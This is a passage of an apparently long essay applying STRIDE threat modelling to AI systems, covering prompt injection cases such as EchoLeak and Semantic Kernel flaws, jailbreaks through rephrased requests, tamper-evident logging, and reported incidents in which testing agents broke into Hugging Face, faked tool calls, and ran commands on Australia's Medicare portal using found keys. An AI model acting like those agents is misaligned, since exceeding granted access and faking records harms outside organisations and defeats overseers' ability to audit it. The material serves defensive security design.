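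These ratings resemble Microsoft's ratings for elevation of privilege in Windows, which can't fall below important just because the attack needs the user's cooperation. The AI ratings are slightly more lenient, because one click lowers an injection to important. In Windows, following a link doesn't count as the "extensive" interaction needed to lower a critical rating.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz give a full safety bypass the highest impact score, the same as a leak of personal data, and give direct prompt injection the highest likelihood score. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 5 × 5 = 25, which is critical. A direct jailbreak of a chatbot without tools could therefore be critical on their scale but receive no rating from Microsoft.

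Rating by consequence works well for a flaw that someone has already reported, because the reporter has to show what it does. It is less useful to a team still designing a product, because the consequences depend on tools the product may not have yet. If a company connects its chatbot to customers' mailboxes next year, an injection that used to produce rude answers may become critical, even if the model hasn't changed. The team would have to repeat the rating every time the model gets a new tool. Bandara and colleagues have the opposite problem, because they file prompt injection under their seventh letter regardless of what the injection does.

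### Four cases

The table compares the answers on particular cases. A system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to the model, and a service account is an account that belongs to a program instead of a person.

| Case | Whose authority the attack uses | Boundary it crosses | Letter that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks a chatbot that has no tools | The user's own | None between accounts, only the developer's rules on content | None, or elevation of privilege if refusals count as permissions |
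| A user extracts a system prompt | The user's own | Between the developer's instructions and the public | Information disclosure, if the prompt contains anything secret |
| An email injects instructions into an assistant that can read the mailbox | The mailbox owner's, through the assistant | Between an outside sender and the mailbox | Elevation of privilege, with information disclosure if data gets out |
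| A user steers an agent with a service account to other people's records | The service account's | Between one user's records and another's | Elevation of privilege, with information disclosure |

Organizations disagree about whether extracting a system prompt counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft says it does not. But CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, lists a 2026 vulnerability in the product OpsTree REMS that lets logged-in users make an assistant reveal its hidden instructions. The stated danger is that the instructions help an attacker write better injections.

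The harm a prompt injection can do depends largely on what the system prompt contains. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the entry for prompt injection in a public list of software weaknesses, gives the example of a joke-telling agent whose system prompt includes a secret token. When a user asks about the secret, the agent tells a joke and then reveals the token. MITRE suggests instructing the agent to refuse such requests and keeping the secret out of the prompt. Keeping it out would be much safer, because the prompt would then contain little to disclose.

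Suppose a personnel agent uses a service account that can read every salary in the company, and an employee named Ben asks it for Maria's. If the agent queries the database, it will get the record because its account has permission. If the only obstacle is a line in the agent's instructions telling it to show people only their own salaries, Ben can get Maria's by persuading the agent to ignore that line. His jailbreak is then also an elevation of privilege. If the agent instead queried the database with Ben's permissions, a jailbreak could get him only his own salary.

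GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a list of reported flaws with this weakness, includes one in GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and discuss problems with it. An attacker could use prompt injection to get the contents of a private issue through a model.

Having the assistant query the mailbox with the user's own permissions would not protect it, because the user is entitled to read everything in it. The attack succeeds when a stranger gets the assistant to use the user's legitimate access.

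### How EchoLeak was classified

EchoLeak was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a company's emails and documents. Text in an outsider's email could lead Copilot to expose internal data without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft disclosed the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 in June 2025, after fixing it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation.

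The researchers who found EchoLeak described it in terms of privilege, saying in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. Microsoft titled the flaw "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", as listed in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The two descriptions are compatible because Microsoft named the result, while the researchers explained how an outsider could cause it.

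The official cause has since changed. In August 2025, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, listed it as command injection, while GCVE now lists a broader class covering all types of injection. Neither used CWE-1427, the entry written for language models, although MITRE had published it in November 2024.

The severity scores are more revealing. On CVSS, the standard ten-point scale, Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 and the US National Vulnerability Database at 7.5. Both judged the attack simple to carry out and thought it needed no account and no help from the victim. Both also rated the harm to confidentiality as high. They disagreed about whether it did slight harm to integrity as well, and about its "scope". In CVSS, the scope changes when a flaw in one component affects resources that a different authority controls. Putting each combination of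 these two judgments into the CVSS formula gives four possible scores:

| | No harm to integrity | Slight harm to integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Scope unchanged | 7.5 (National Vulnerability Database) | 8.2 |
| Scope changed | 8.6 | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

The scope decision accounts for 1.1 of the 1.8 points between the two organizations' scores. Scope is the closest thing in CVSS to a test of whether an attacker has crossed a privilege boundary, so the organizations disagreed about something very like elevation of privilege. Microsoft's decision seems better, because an outside sender has no authority over the mailbox. The other decision makes sense only if Copilot and the data it reads count as one component.

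### Code execution through agent frameworks

Microsoft (2026) describes two flaws, since fixed, in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. Each could let an attacker use prompt injection to take control of the machine that ran the agent.

Microsoft's researchers demonstrated one flaw using an agent that searched for hotels. The framework inserted the city name the model supplied into a short piece of code and ran it. A filter meant to stop anything dangerous was incomplete, so an attacker who influenced the city name could run their own code.

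The other flaw involved a sandbox, an isolated environment in which an agent can run code safely. The framework's developers had accidentally given the model access to a function that could copy files out of the sandbox to anywhere on the host machine.

These flaws are elevation of privilege even on a narrow reading, because Microsoft's Windows definition begins with running arbitrary code. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) classifies the hotel-search flaw as remote code execution. The Windows bug bar also has a rule that would suit many injections, under which a flaw that combines with by-design behavior to produce something worse is rated by the worse outcome.

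The flaws are also good evidence against equating elevation of privilege with bypassing alignment. Searching for hotels is not a forbidden request. Microsoft says the model worked as designed, turning language into tool calls, and blames the framework and tools for trusting the result. The repairs were also in the framework and did not require retraining a model. The framework now allows only known safe operations in the search code and no longer lets the model call the copying function.

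Microsoft advises developers that "your LLM is not a security boundary". Developers should treat any value the model can influence as if an attacker had chosen it.

### Why a model is hard to repair

MITRE classifies prompt injection (CWE-1427) as a special case of command injection, in which an attacker gets a program to treat data as a command. The consequences, which MITRE calls "entirely contextual", range from offensive output to running code, and gaining privileges is only one of them. In MITRE's main example, a program prompts a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries, and someone adds a request for a pirate poem about parrots. The program follows an instruction it shouldn't, but nobody's privileges change.

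MITRE also warns that jailbreaks and indirect injection may have a different underlying weakness. For example, a malicious collection of code could replace the instructions of the AI in the code editor Eclipse Theia, and GCVE lists this flaw both under CWE-1427 and under a weakness for including functionality from an untrusted source. MITRE has a separate entry for products that don't check what a model produces, and that entry seems closer to what went wrong in Semantic Kernel.

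In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing prompt injection to older injection attacks gives developers false confidence. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for something like a name. Developers can prevent this by sending their own command and the field's contents to the database separately, so that the database never runs the contents as a command.

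A language model has no equivalent separation between instructions and data, because both reach it as text. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score job applications, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. Developers can mark the application as data and train the model to ignore instructions in it, but he thinks these measures can only reduce the risk and that a complete fix may never exist.

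MITRE is more optimistic and rates cleaning up the user's input as highly effective. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can always find another way to say the same thing. He is more convincing, because although the program in the parrot example can reject anything that isn't a weakness number, no such rule would work for emails or job applications.

He suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The company in the earlier example could repair its reporting program by adding a check on the clerk's permissions. But an assistant that has read the owner's request and a stranger's email can't reliably identify whose instructions it is following, so a developer can't simply have it check that person's permissions. This supports treating the mailbox attack as elevation of privilege. It has little bearing on the jailbroken chatbot,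 whose user isn't borrowing anyone's authority.

### What the bounty programs pay for

Companies that pay outsiders to report flaws have to decide which of these attacks are worth money. Under its rules of late 2024, Microsoft offered $4,000 to $30,000 for critical or important flaws in Copilot. It normally excluded prompt injections that affected only the attacker or produced content that only the attacker saw. It also excluded cases in which the model merely pretended to run code. (The chatbot in the 2026 STRIDE-AI test, which may have invented its list of users and passwords, might well have failed that rule.)

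Google started a dedicated program for AI flaws in October 2025, and accounts of its rules seem to conflict. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. But OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two prompt injections as examples of what qualifies. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other sends an attacker a summary of all the victim's email. Google probably excludes injections that only change a model's output and pays for those that make it act against someone. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, Google wants jailbreaks reported through the feedback feature in each product.

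Both companies would therefore probably pay for a serious attack on a mailbox and not for a jailbroken chatbot. This matches the strict definition of elevation of privilege but is weak evidence for it. A company might consider jailbreaks serious and still exclude them because there are too many or because it can't fix them quickly.

### Whether a refusal is an access control

The disagreement is about whether a model's refusals count as an access control. An ordinary access control checks who is asking, what they want to do, and to which resource. The wording of the request makes no difference, and a file server whose decisions depended on it would be considered broken. A model's refusals depend heavily on wording, and the model often can't reliably identify who is asking. In the experiments on extracting books from chatbots, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused a plain request but complied after 258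 random variations of it.

But an intruder who exploits a website's faulty password check still gains privilege, so the unreliability of a model's refusals doesn't by itself determine whether bypassing them is elevation of privilege. A better test is whether someone relies on the refusal to keep one person away from what belongs to another.

Microsoft's Windows bug bar similarly defines a "security assurance" as a feature that customers expect to protect them because Microsoft has told them, explicitly or implicitly, that they can rely on it. By that standard, the line in the personnel agent's instructions is an access control, though a very poor one, if the company using the agent relies on that line to keep salaries private. A public chatbot's refusal to write an insulting poem is not an access control, because it applies to everyone alike and protects nobody's account or data.

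The Windows bug bar also has a class outside STRIDE's six threats, "security feature bypass", for attacks that get past a protective feature such as disk encryption. A jailbreak of a chatbot without tools would fit this class better than elevation of privilege, provided the developer presents refusals as a security feature. In its AI classification, Microsoft instead treats harmful output as a content issue.

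A team can build a threat model without settling whether jailbreaks and prompt injection are elevation of privilege in general. It can go through the diagram and mark every place where only the model's refusal prevents a person from getting something they shouldn't have. Each marked place lacks an access control, and the team should add one that doesn't depend on the model's answer.

### Limiting permissions or training the model

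The category a team chooses for an attack affects where it looks for a defense. Engineers normally check permissions when the attack is called "elevation of privilege", whereas calling it "alignment bypass" leads them to consider training the model, filtering its output or rewriting its instructions.

A chatbot without tools has hardly any permissions to reduce, so a team that wants fewer jailbreaks has to rely on training and filters. Permissions matter far more for a mailbox assistant. Schneier and colleagues agree, although they reserve the term "privilege escalation" for jailbreaking. They think nobody can fix prompt injection in current language models, so defenders should assume it will succeed and limit what an agent can do afterwards.

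David C likewise recommends safeguards outside the model. A team should assume that an attacker can use every tool the model can, and ask what the worst result would be. He also passes on a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. If it has read text from several people, the safest version leaves only what all of them may do:

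remaining permissions = *P*(owner) ∩ *P*(sender 1) ∩ *P*(sender 2) ∩ …

Here *P* stands for the set of actions each person may take. For an assistant that has just read a stranger's email, the rule works out like this:

| Action | Owner | Stranger | Assistant after reading the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the owner a message | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the rest of the mailbox | Yes | No | No |
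| Forward the owner's mail | Yes | No | No |

The assistant can still summarize the email for its owner. It could not have leaked data as Copilot did in EchoLeak, provided it started without any of the owner's other mail in its context. The same rule leaves the personnel agent with Ben's own permissions, which protects Maria's salary.

Under this rule, the assistant can't check whether a meeting the stranger proposes clashes with the owner's calendar, so a team might let the owner approve each such step. The rule also doesn't stop the stranger from distorting the summary, for example by making an ordinary invoice look urgent.

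Changing the model or its instructions inconveniences users less, because the assistant keeps all its abilities, but any given attack may still succeed. In the 2026 STRIDE-AI test, the defenses changed the text that reached the model but not its permissions, and 10 percent of indirect injections still worked. If each email had an independent 10 percent chance of success, a stranger who sent 20 would have an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once. One success could expose years of correspondence if the assistant had full access to the mailbox, but would produce a misleading summary under the stricter permissions.

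Some products can't work with permissions that small. If the remaining risk is also unacceptable, David C says the product may not be a good use for a language model.

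## Repudiation: logging and tracing model outputs and agent actions

After a jailbreak or an injection succeeds, someone has to work out what happened, and the people involved may have good reasons to deny their part in it. STRIDE covers such denials under repudiation, the category that machine learning mappings cover least. Microsoft's 2019 list doesn't compare any of its eleven attacks to repudiation, and Sophos lists only deepfakes under it. This is probably because most mappings start from published research, where attacks make a model give wrong answers, reveal something or slow down, and repudiation does none of these.

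Suppose a company has a purchasing agent that reads emailed invoices and pays them. An employee named Priya asks it to pay this week's invoices, and it sends $9,000 to an account that nobody at the company recognizes. The company then has three questions to answer:

| Question | What someone might deny |
|---|---|
| Who made the request? | Priya says that somebody else used her account |
| Which model produced the output, and from what context? | The model's provider says its model never produced that payment instruction |
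| On whose authority did the agent act? | Priya says she never authorized a payment to a new account |

Knowing who made a request and which model produced the output doesn't establish who decided on the action. If an email contained an injected instruction, the request came from Priya and the output came from the provider's model, but the instruction to pay that account came from the email.

### Three readings of the category

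Mauri and Damiani apply non-repudiation only to the model, and say that nobody should be able to disown its outputs. This is very close to their definition of authenticity, and they don't explain the difference.

Suppose a model provider and a customer share a secret key, and the provider uses it to compute a short code for each answer. The customer can check the code to confirm that the answer is authentic, but can't prove this to a court, because the customer also has the key and could have computed the code. If the provider instead signs each answer with a private key that nobody else holds, anyone can check the signature, and the provider can't plausibly disown the answer.

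Mauri and Damiani also apply the property unevenly. They leave repudiation out of their 2021 table of threats to seven kinds of data, but in their appendix on the solar plants they list it for four of nine assets: the combined stream of training and validation data, the input stream, the model's parameters and settings, and the prediction stream. They don't list it for batch predictions, although an employee who ignored a warning in a batch would have just as much reason to deny that it existed.

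STRIDE-AI (2026) replaces repudiation with "provenance loss". Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz justify the change by the need to trace outputs to data sources, but their example is an attacker who disables the inference logs. These are different problems, because an inference log can show which documents a chatbot read before it answered, but not which training records led it to answer that way. To trace those, a team would need records of how it assembled the training set.

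OWASP interprets repudiation most broadly. Its threat "Repudiation & Untraceability" covers any action by an agent that nobody can trace or account for, because the logs record too little or the agent's decisions are too opaque. In one of its scenarios, an attacker alters a financial agent's records to leave out fraudulent transactions. In another, a company in a regulated industry has such poor logs that it can't show whether its agent's decisions were legal, even if nobody denies them.

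The Cloud Security Alliance describes a variant, STRIDE+LM, that adds a separate category, "Lack of Accountability", for actions without clear governance or ownership. The distinction is fair, because complete logs of the purchasing agent wouldn't help much if the company had never decided who was responsible for the agent's payments.

OWASP's interpretation of repudiation is probably the most useful to a team at the design stage, because the team can check for missing logs more easily than it can predict denials. Mauri and Damiani's interpretation is narrower but easier to test.

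### What the record has to hold

Microsoft recommends "logging, attribution, and audit trails for prompts, tools, and outputs" in AI systems that are in use. For the $9,000 payment, a sufficient record would look something like this:

| Field | What the company would record | What it could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Priya's account, session and the time | Whether the request came through her login |
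| Model version | The exact version, or a hash of the weights | Whether an update had changed the agent's behavior |
| Full context | The developer's instructions, Priya's request and the text of every invoice, as the model received them | Whether an invoice contained instructions |
| Sampling settings | The degree of randomness and the random seed | How far chance affected the output |
| Tool calls | The payment order and the bank's reply | What the agent actually did |
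| Approvals | Who approved the payment, when, and what their screen showed | Whether the approver could see the new account number |
| Output | The agent's message to Priya | What the agent reported having done |

The context is the easiest field to get wrong. The log should hold the text the model received, not a link to the source document or a copy of the original file. The sender of a linked invoice can replace it after the attack, and the application may have shortened a long document before passing it to the model.

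The tool itself should record the calls made to it. In the 2026 STRIDE-AI test, the chatbot's output stated that it had made a customer an administrator. A log of the chatbot's messages would only have repeated that claim, but a log kept by the account system would have shown whether the change was made.

An entry marked "approved" is also weak evidence by itself. OWASP warns that attackers can overwhelm human reviewers with requests until they approve things in a hurry. It recommends flagging risky outputs that a reviewer first rejects and later approves in suspicious circumstances. To support this, the log must keep both decisions.

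### A chain of hashes

A log is poor evidence if the person under suspicion can edit it. OWASP recommends cryptographically signed, immutable logs, and a hash chain is a common way to make edits detectable.

A hash function *H* turns a text of any length into a short code of fixed length. With a secure function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. In a hash chain, each new hash covers the new record and the previous hash:

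*h*_i = *H*(*h*_{i−1} ‖ *r*_i)

Here *r*_i is the *i*th record and ‖ means joining two texts end to end. Every hash therefore depends on all the earlier records.

A toy version makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Let each record be only the amount of a payment, start with *h*₀ = 500, and calculate each hash by multiplying the previous one by 31, adding the amount and keeping the remainder after division by 997. Someone later changes the $9,000 payment to $900:

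| Entry | Original amount | Original hash | Altered amount | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 | 665 | $120 | 665 |
| 2 | $9,000 | 702 | $900 | 578 |
| 3 | $45 | 870 | $45 | 17 |

If an auditor recorded the latest hash, 870, before the change, the auditor can recalculate the chain, get 17 and know that someone has altered the log. The toy formula is too weak for real use because the forger could also change the last payment to $898, which brings the final hash back to 870. Nobody knows how to find such a correction with SHA-256.

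The protection depends on someone else holding the latest hash. Whoever controls the whole log can change entry 2, recalculate everything after it and present a consistent chain. They can also delete the most recent entries, since the shorter chain is still valid. The company should regularly send the latest hash to an auditor or a customer, though entries logged since the last transfer can still be changed without detection. Mauri and Damiani suggest distributed ledgers as a control for machine learning systems. These also link records with hashes, but several parties hold copies, so no single party can change the records unnoticed.

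A hash chain doesn't show that records were true when they were logged, so it would preserve a faked command unchanged. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports an example from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. The research organization METR found that the agents had explored ways to make it look as though they had run different commands. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successfully faked tool calls, though METR described the faking as small in scale.

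It also doesn't show that the log is complete, because an event that nobody recorded leaves no gap. The company can check for both problems by comparing logs from different systems. If the bank reports three payments and the agent's log contains two, the agent's log is missing one.

### Why a replay may give a different answer

Even with a complete record, a company often can't check a disputed output by giving the same context to the same model again.

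A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the service usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Recording the random seed, or setting the service to always take the most likely token, removes this source of variation. The output can still vary because computers round intermediate results, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits gets 100 if it starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, but 101 if it adds the two 0.4s together first and then adds 100. On a busy server, the order can depend on how many other customers' requests the machine is processing. If two tokens have almost equal probabilities, this difference may change which one is ranked higher, and all the later text can change too.

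Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They asked a model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected their order, all 1,000 responses were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

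Few commercial services promise this, and a replay can also fail if the provider has retired the model or a web page has changed. The company should store the output rather than expect to regenerate it.

### Checking which model produced an output

A provider's signature proves that it issued an answer, but the provider could still have used a cheaper model than the one it named. Researchers have worked on tests for such substitutions that allow for small numerical differences.

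*TOPLOC* (2025), by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, has the provider save a fingerprint of the model's internal values as it generates text, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker with the same weights runs the finished text through the model and compares the values, allowing for rounding. Checking is much faster than generating the text because the checker already has all the tokens and can process them at once.

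*DiFR* (2025), by Karvonen and colleagues, can work from the text alone if the provider and the checker use the same random seed. Almost every token should then match the one the checker's copy of the model would have chosen. Within 300 tokens, the method could distinguish almost perfectly between a model and a version with its weights compressed to 4 bits.

Both tests require the weights, so a customer of a closed model would have to rely on the provider or an auditor with access. They also give statistical evidence, not proof. OWASP wrote in December 2025 that cryptographic attestation for language models did not yet exist, which still reasonably describes what these two methods lack. Even a perfect test would show only that the model named in the log could have produced the logged output from the logged context, not who supplied that context.

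### On whose authority

Agents usually act through what OWASP calls non-human identities, such as service accounts and keys. If the purchasing agent pays every invoice through one service account, the same account appears in the bank's log whether the request came from Priya, a colleague or an intruder.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the standards that websites use for logins. The agent would carry credentials that identify itself and the user, and a delegation token stating what the user has allowed it to do. Priya's token might permit payments of up to $2,000 to existing suppliers. The bank could then refuse the $9,000 payment, and its log would show whose delegation the agent had tried to use. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on a proposed project to apply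 identity standards to agents.

Logs record which identity made each request, so an attacker who uses someone else's credentials can make them point to the wrong culprit. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker finds an agent's long-lived key in badly configured cloud storage and uses it to impersonate the agent across a company's services. In another, an attacker performs sensitive actions with somebody else's login so that the other person gets the blame. Keys that expire quickly reduce this risk.

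Even without a theft, identity records aren't enough to trace an injection to its source. The log would correctly show that Priya delegated a task to the purchasing agent and that the agent paid the money. Only the saved context would show that the account number came from instructions in a stranger's invoice. A company with excellent identity records that deleted the context would probably blame Priya.

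### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes some of this compulsory for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Three articles divide up the work:

- Article 12 requires that high-risk systems be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use.
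- Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop or market these systems, to keep the automatic logs under their control.
- Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, the organizations that use the systems.

Providers and deployers must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

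These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). They now apply from December 2, 2027, for uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

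Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for instance from camera images. Their logs must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the Act doesn't specify whether a log must include the full context or the model version. A recruiter could plausibly keep a log that complies with the Act and shows when the system rejected an applicant, but not the model's input text. The purchasing agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

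### What logs cost

Storing the logs is fairly cheap. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day, each with 20,000 tokens of context at about four bytes a token, produces 800 megabytes of text a day, or 144 gigabytes in six months. Microsoft counts logging, review and human approval as operational overhead, and most of that overhead is people's time.

The larger problem is that a complete log collects everything people tell the system and everything it reads for them. The purchasing agent's log would hold suppliers' bank details and perhaps employees' home addresses. Logging the context to deal with repudiation therefore creates a new data store that the company needs to protect against information disclosure.

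Outsiders can get such records in several ways. OpenAI had to notify customers after a security incident at Mixpanel, an analytics company it used. The affected data included organization or user IDs, and OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. Courts may also want the logs. SoylentNews (2025) carried a report that a US court had ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT logs indefinitely, including chats users had deleted. One user objected that he had sent the chatbot "highly sensitive personal and commercial information", but the judge refused to let him intervene in the case.

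Deletion also conflicts with a hash chain, because the chain can't be recalculated once a record is removed. The company can avoid this by hashing each record separately, building the chain from those hashes and storing the records elsewhere, so that it can delete a record and leave its hash. If the deleted record had few possible contents, such as a positive or negative test result, someone could recover it by hashing every possibility and comparing the results with the remaining hash. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this, provided the company deletes the number along with the record.

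### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an experimental internal model a research task about public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The agent was supposed to use published statistics, but it found a way to run commands on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened non-public files. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admits that it should have handled its response better. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

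Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents later tabled in Australia's parliament. The dates are in Australian time:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
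| September 11 | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

(Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from June 18, the date in the United States.)

This is closer to OWASP's untraceability than to repudiation in the ordinary sense, because OpenAI never denied the breach, and for almost three months the agency didn't know it had anything to ask OpenAI about.

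During the first 54 days, OpenAI evidently had a record that nobody had examined. It found the breach when, after the Hugging Face attack, it reviewed what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". That attack came to light much faster. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual API calls on July 19, and OpenAI found evidence against its own agents the next day. OpenAI concedes that earlier signals could have triggered a faster response to the Hugging Face attack too.

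A log of the agent's outgoing requests and the server's replies, checked by software as the agent worked, is therefore the record most likely to have shortened the Medicare delay. A list of the addresses the agent visited wouldn't have been enough. According to OpenAI's email, the commands went through the portal's public reporting interface, so the list would have shown a research agent visiting a public statistics site, as its task required. The requests and replies would have shown that the agent met repeated blocks, ran commands and created a test file on a government server, none of which a search for published figures should involve. A check for attempts to run commands or write files on outside servers might have caught this on the first day, though it would also raise false alarms when agents fill in ordinary web forms.

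Better logs would have done less to shorten the next 29 days, which OpenAI attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The extra time didn't produce an accurate account. The email of September 10 said OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, but the company's later statement, reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), says the agent retrieved some. OpenAI could have sent the agency the times, the requests and the file names in August and let it check its own server. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, has since accepted this, telling a parliamentary hearing that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public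 glare* (2026).

The agency might have detected the breach itself, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says the government's investigation will examine why its systems didn't. If the agent had attached a verifiable identity to its requests, the agency would also have known whom to contact. But an agent's identity can fail to reach the logs. IT-Online says OpenAI's agents reached another agency's statistics through third-party browsing and download services, so that agency's logs would probably have shown those services' addresses instead of OpenAI's. At the Victorian health department, agents used an exposed access key they had found, so the department's log might show only a valid key. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the information was meant to be accessible.

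Searching old records is now expensive. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* reports that the review covers 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, with over 100 organizations notified so far. The review goes back to November 2025, about eleven months before the hearing, so a company that deleted its logs after the EU's six-month minimum would have lost the logs for nearly half of that period.

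An index of every outside server that the agents contacted would have made the search much smaller. At 200 bytes per contact, an index of ten billion contacts would occupy 2 terabytes, 1/25,000 the size of the data under review. It would show which runs to read first, though not what an agent had done to a server.

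## Machine learning failures that fit none of the six categories

When OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, nobody was attacking OpenAI or had told the agent to do it. STRIDE has a category for what happened to the portal, but it is much less clear which category would have led OpenAI to expect the break-in. The categories fit even less well when a customer uses a working model to do harm, or when a model causes harm without an attack.

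### Misuse by people with permission

Siva Kumar and colleagues use the term reprogramming for an attack like one experiment they describe, in which researchers made an image classifier count squares. The attacker designs the input so that the model's ordinary answers carry another meaning, such as "goldfish" for two squares, without changing the model. The researchers imagined someone sending captchas, the picture puzzles that websites use to block automated sign-ups, to a photo service's classifier and using the answers to open spam accounts.

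Siva Kumar and colleagues say that reprogramming compromises integrity and availability. By their own definitions it compromises neither, because nobody has modified the system and authorized users can still reach it. When an attacker reprograms a photo service's model to help create spam accounts, the service loses a little computing time, and most of the harm falls on the websites that receive the accounts.

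Marshall and colleagues treat reprogramming as abuse and say Microsoft would be more likely to disable the offender's account than to open a security incident. Stronger authentication, the first defense they suggest, would keep strangers out of a facial recognition service but would not stop a partner with a valid account from using it to make deepfakes. Disabling the account works in both cases, but only after somebody has noticed the harm.

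Their design review also covers whether an outside company could repurpose a model to "harm Microsoft or its customers". The person whose face appears in a deepfake may not be a customer. She probably isn't on the data-flow diagram, because she has never used the service, so an analyst who goes through it element by element won't consider her. The same is true of people harmed by instructions that somebody got from a jailbroken chatbot.

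*The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) examines two older lists of software risks. In one, only one of twelve risks concerns the software's effect on users, society or the environment. In the other, only two of 64 risks concern users. Nearly all the rest concern harm to the organization or its project.

### Failures without an attacker

Siva Kumar and colleagues also list six unintentional failures, in which a system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The first two concern reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Their paper only points to a collection of cases for reward hacking, so the example in the table comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

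| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The reward that developers specified differs from what they wanted | An agent in a boat-racing game keeps collecting the same targets and never finishes the race |
| Side effects | The system damages its surroundings while pursuing its goal | A robot rewarded only for moving a box knocks over a vase in the way |
| Distributional shift | Conditions in use differ from those in training or testing | Agents that had learned to avoid lava in a simulation failed when researchers moved the lava slightly |
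| Natural adversarial examples | The model misreads an input that nobody altered | Researchers search existing inputs for ones the model gets wrong |
| Common corruption | Ordinary disturbances cause mistakes | Fog or a change in brightness makes image recognition much less accurate |
| Incomplete testing | Developers don't test under realistic conditions | A team prepares for an altered stop sign but not for one that the wind has knocked down |

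For each of their eleven attacks, Siva Kumar and colleagues record whether it compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability. For all six unintentional failures, they instead write "safety of the system", and none of STRIDE's letters stands for safety.

Common corruption closely resembles evasion because fog and an attacker's noise can cause the same wrong answer. A team needs to test for both, because a model that handles fog may still fail against an attacker, whose deliberate changes can move the model's score much further than random ones.

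Natural adversarial examples are harder to separate from attacks. Someone who finds an ordinary photograph that a content filter misclassifies can upload it on purpose. That person is an attacker but has altered nothing, so "tampering" is the wrong category.

### Bias, false answers and overreliance

In a January 2020 post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack criticized Microsoft for neglecting bias. His examples were face recognition that works better for some races than others and a résumé screener that rates racially stereotyped names differently. Marshall and colleagues ask how a team would handle "overtly biased data", but they mean data from trolls, so they treat bias as something an attacker supplies.

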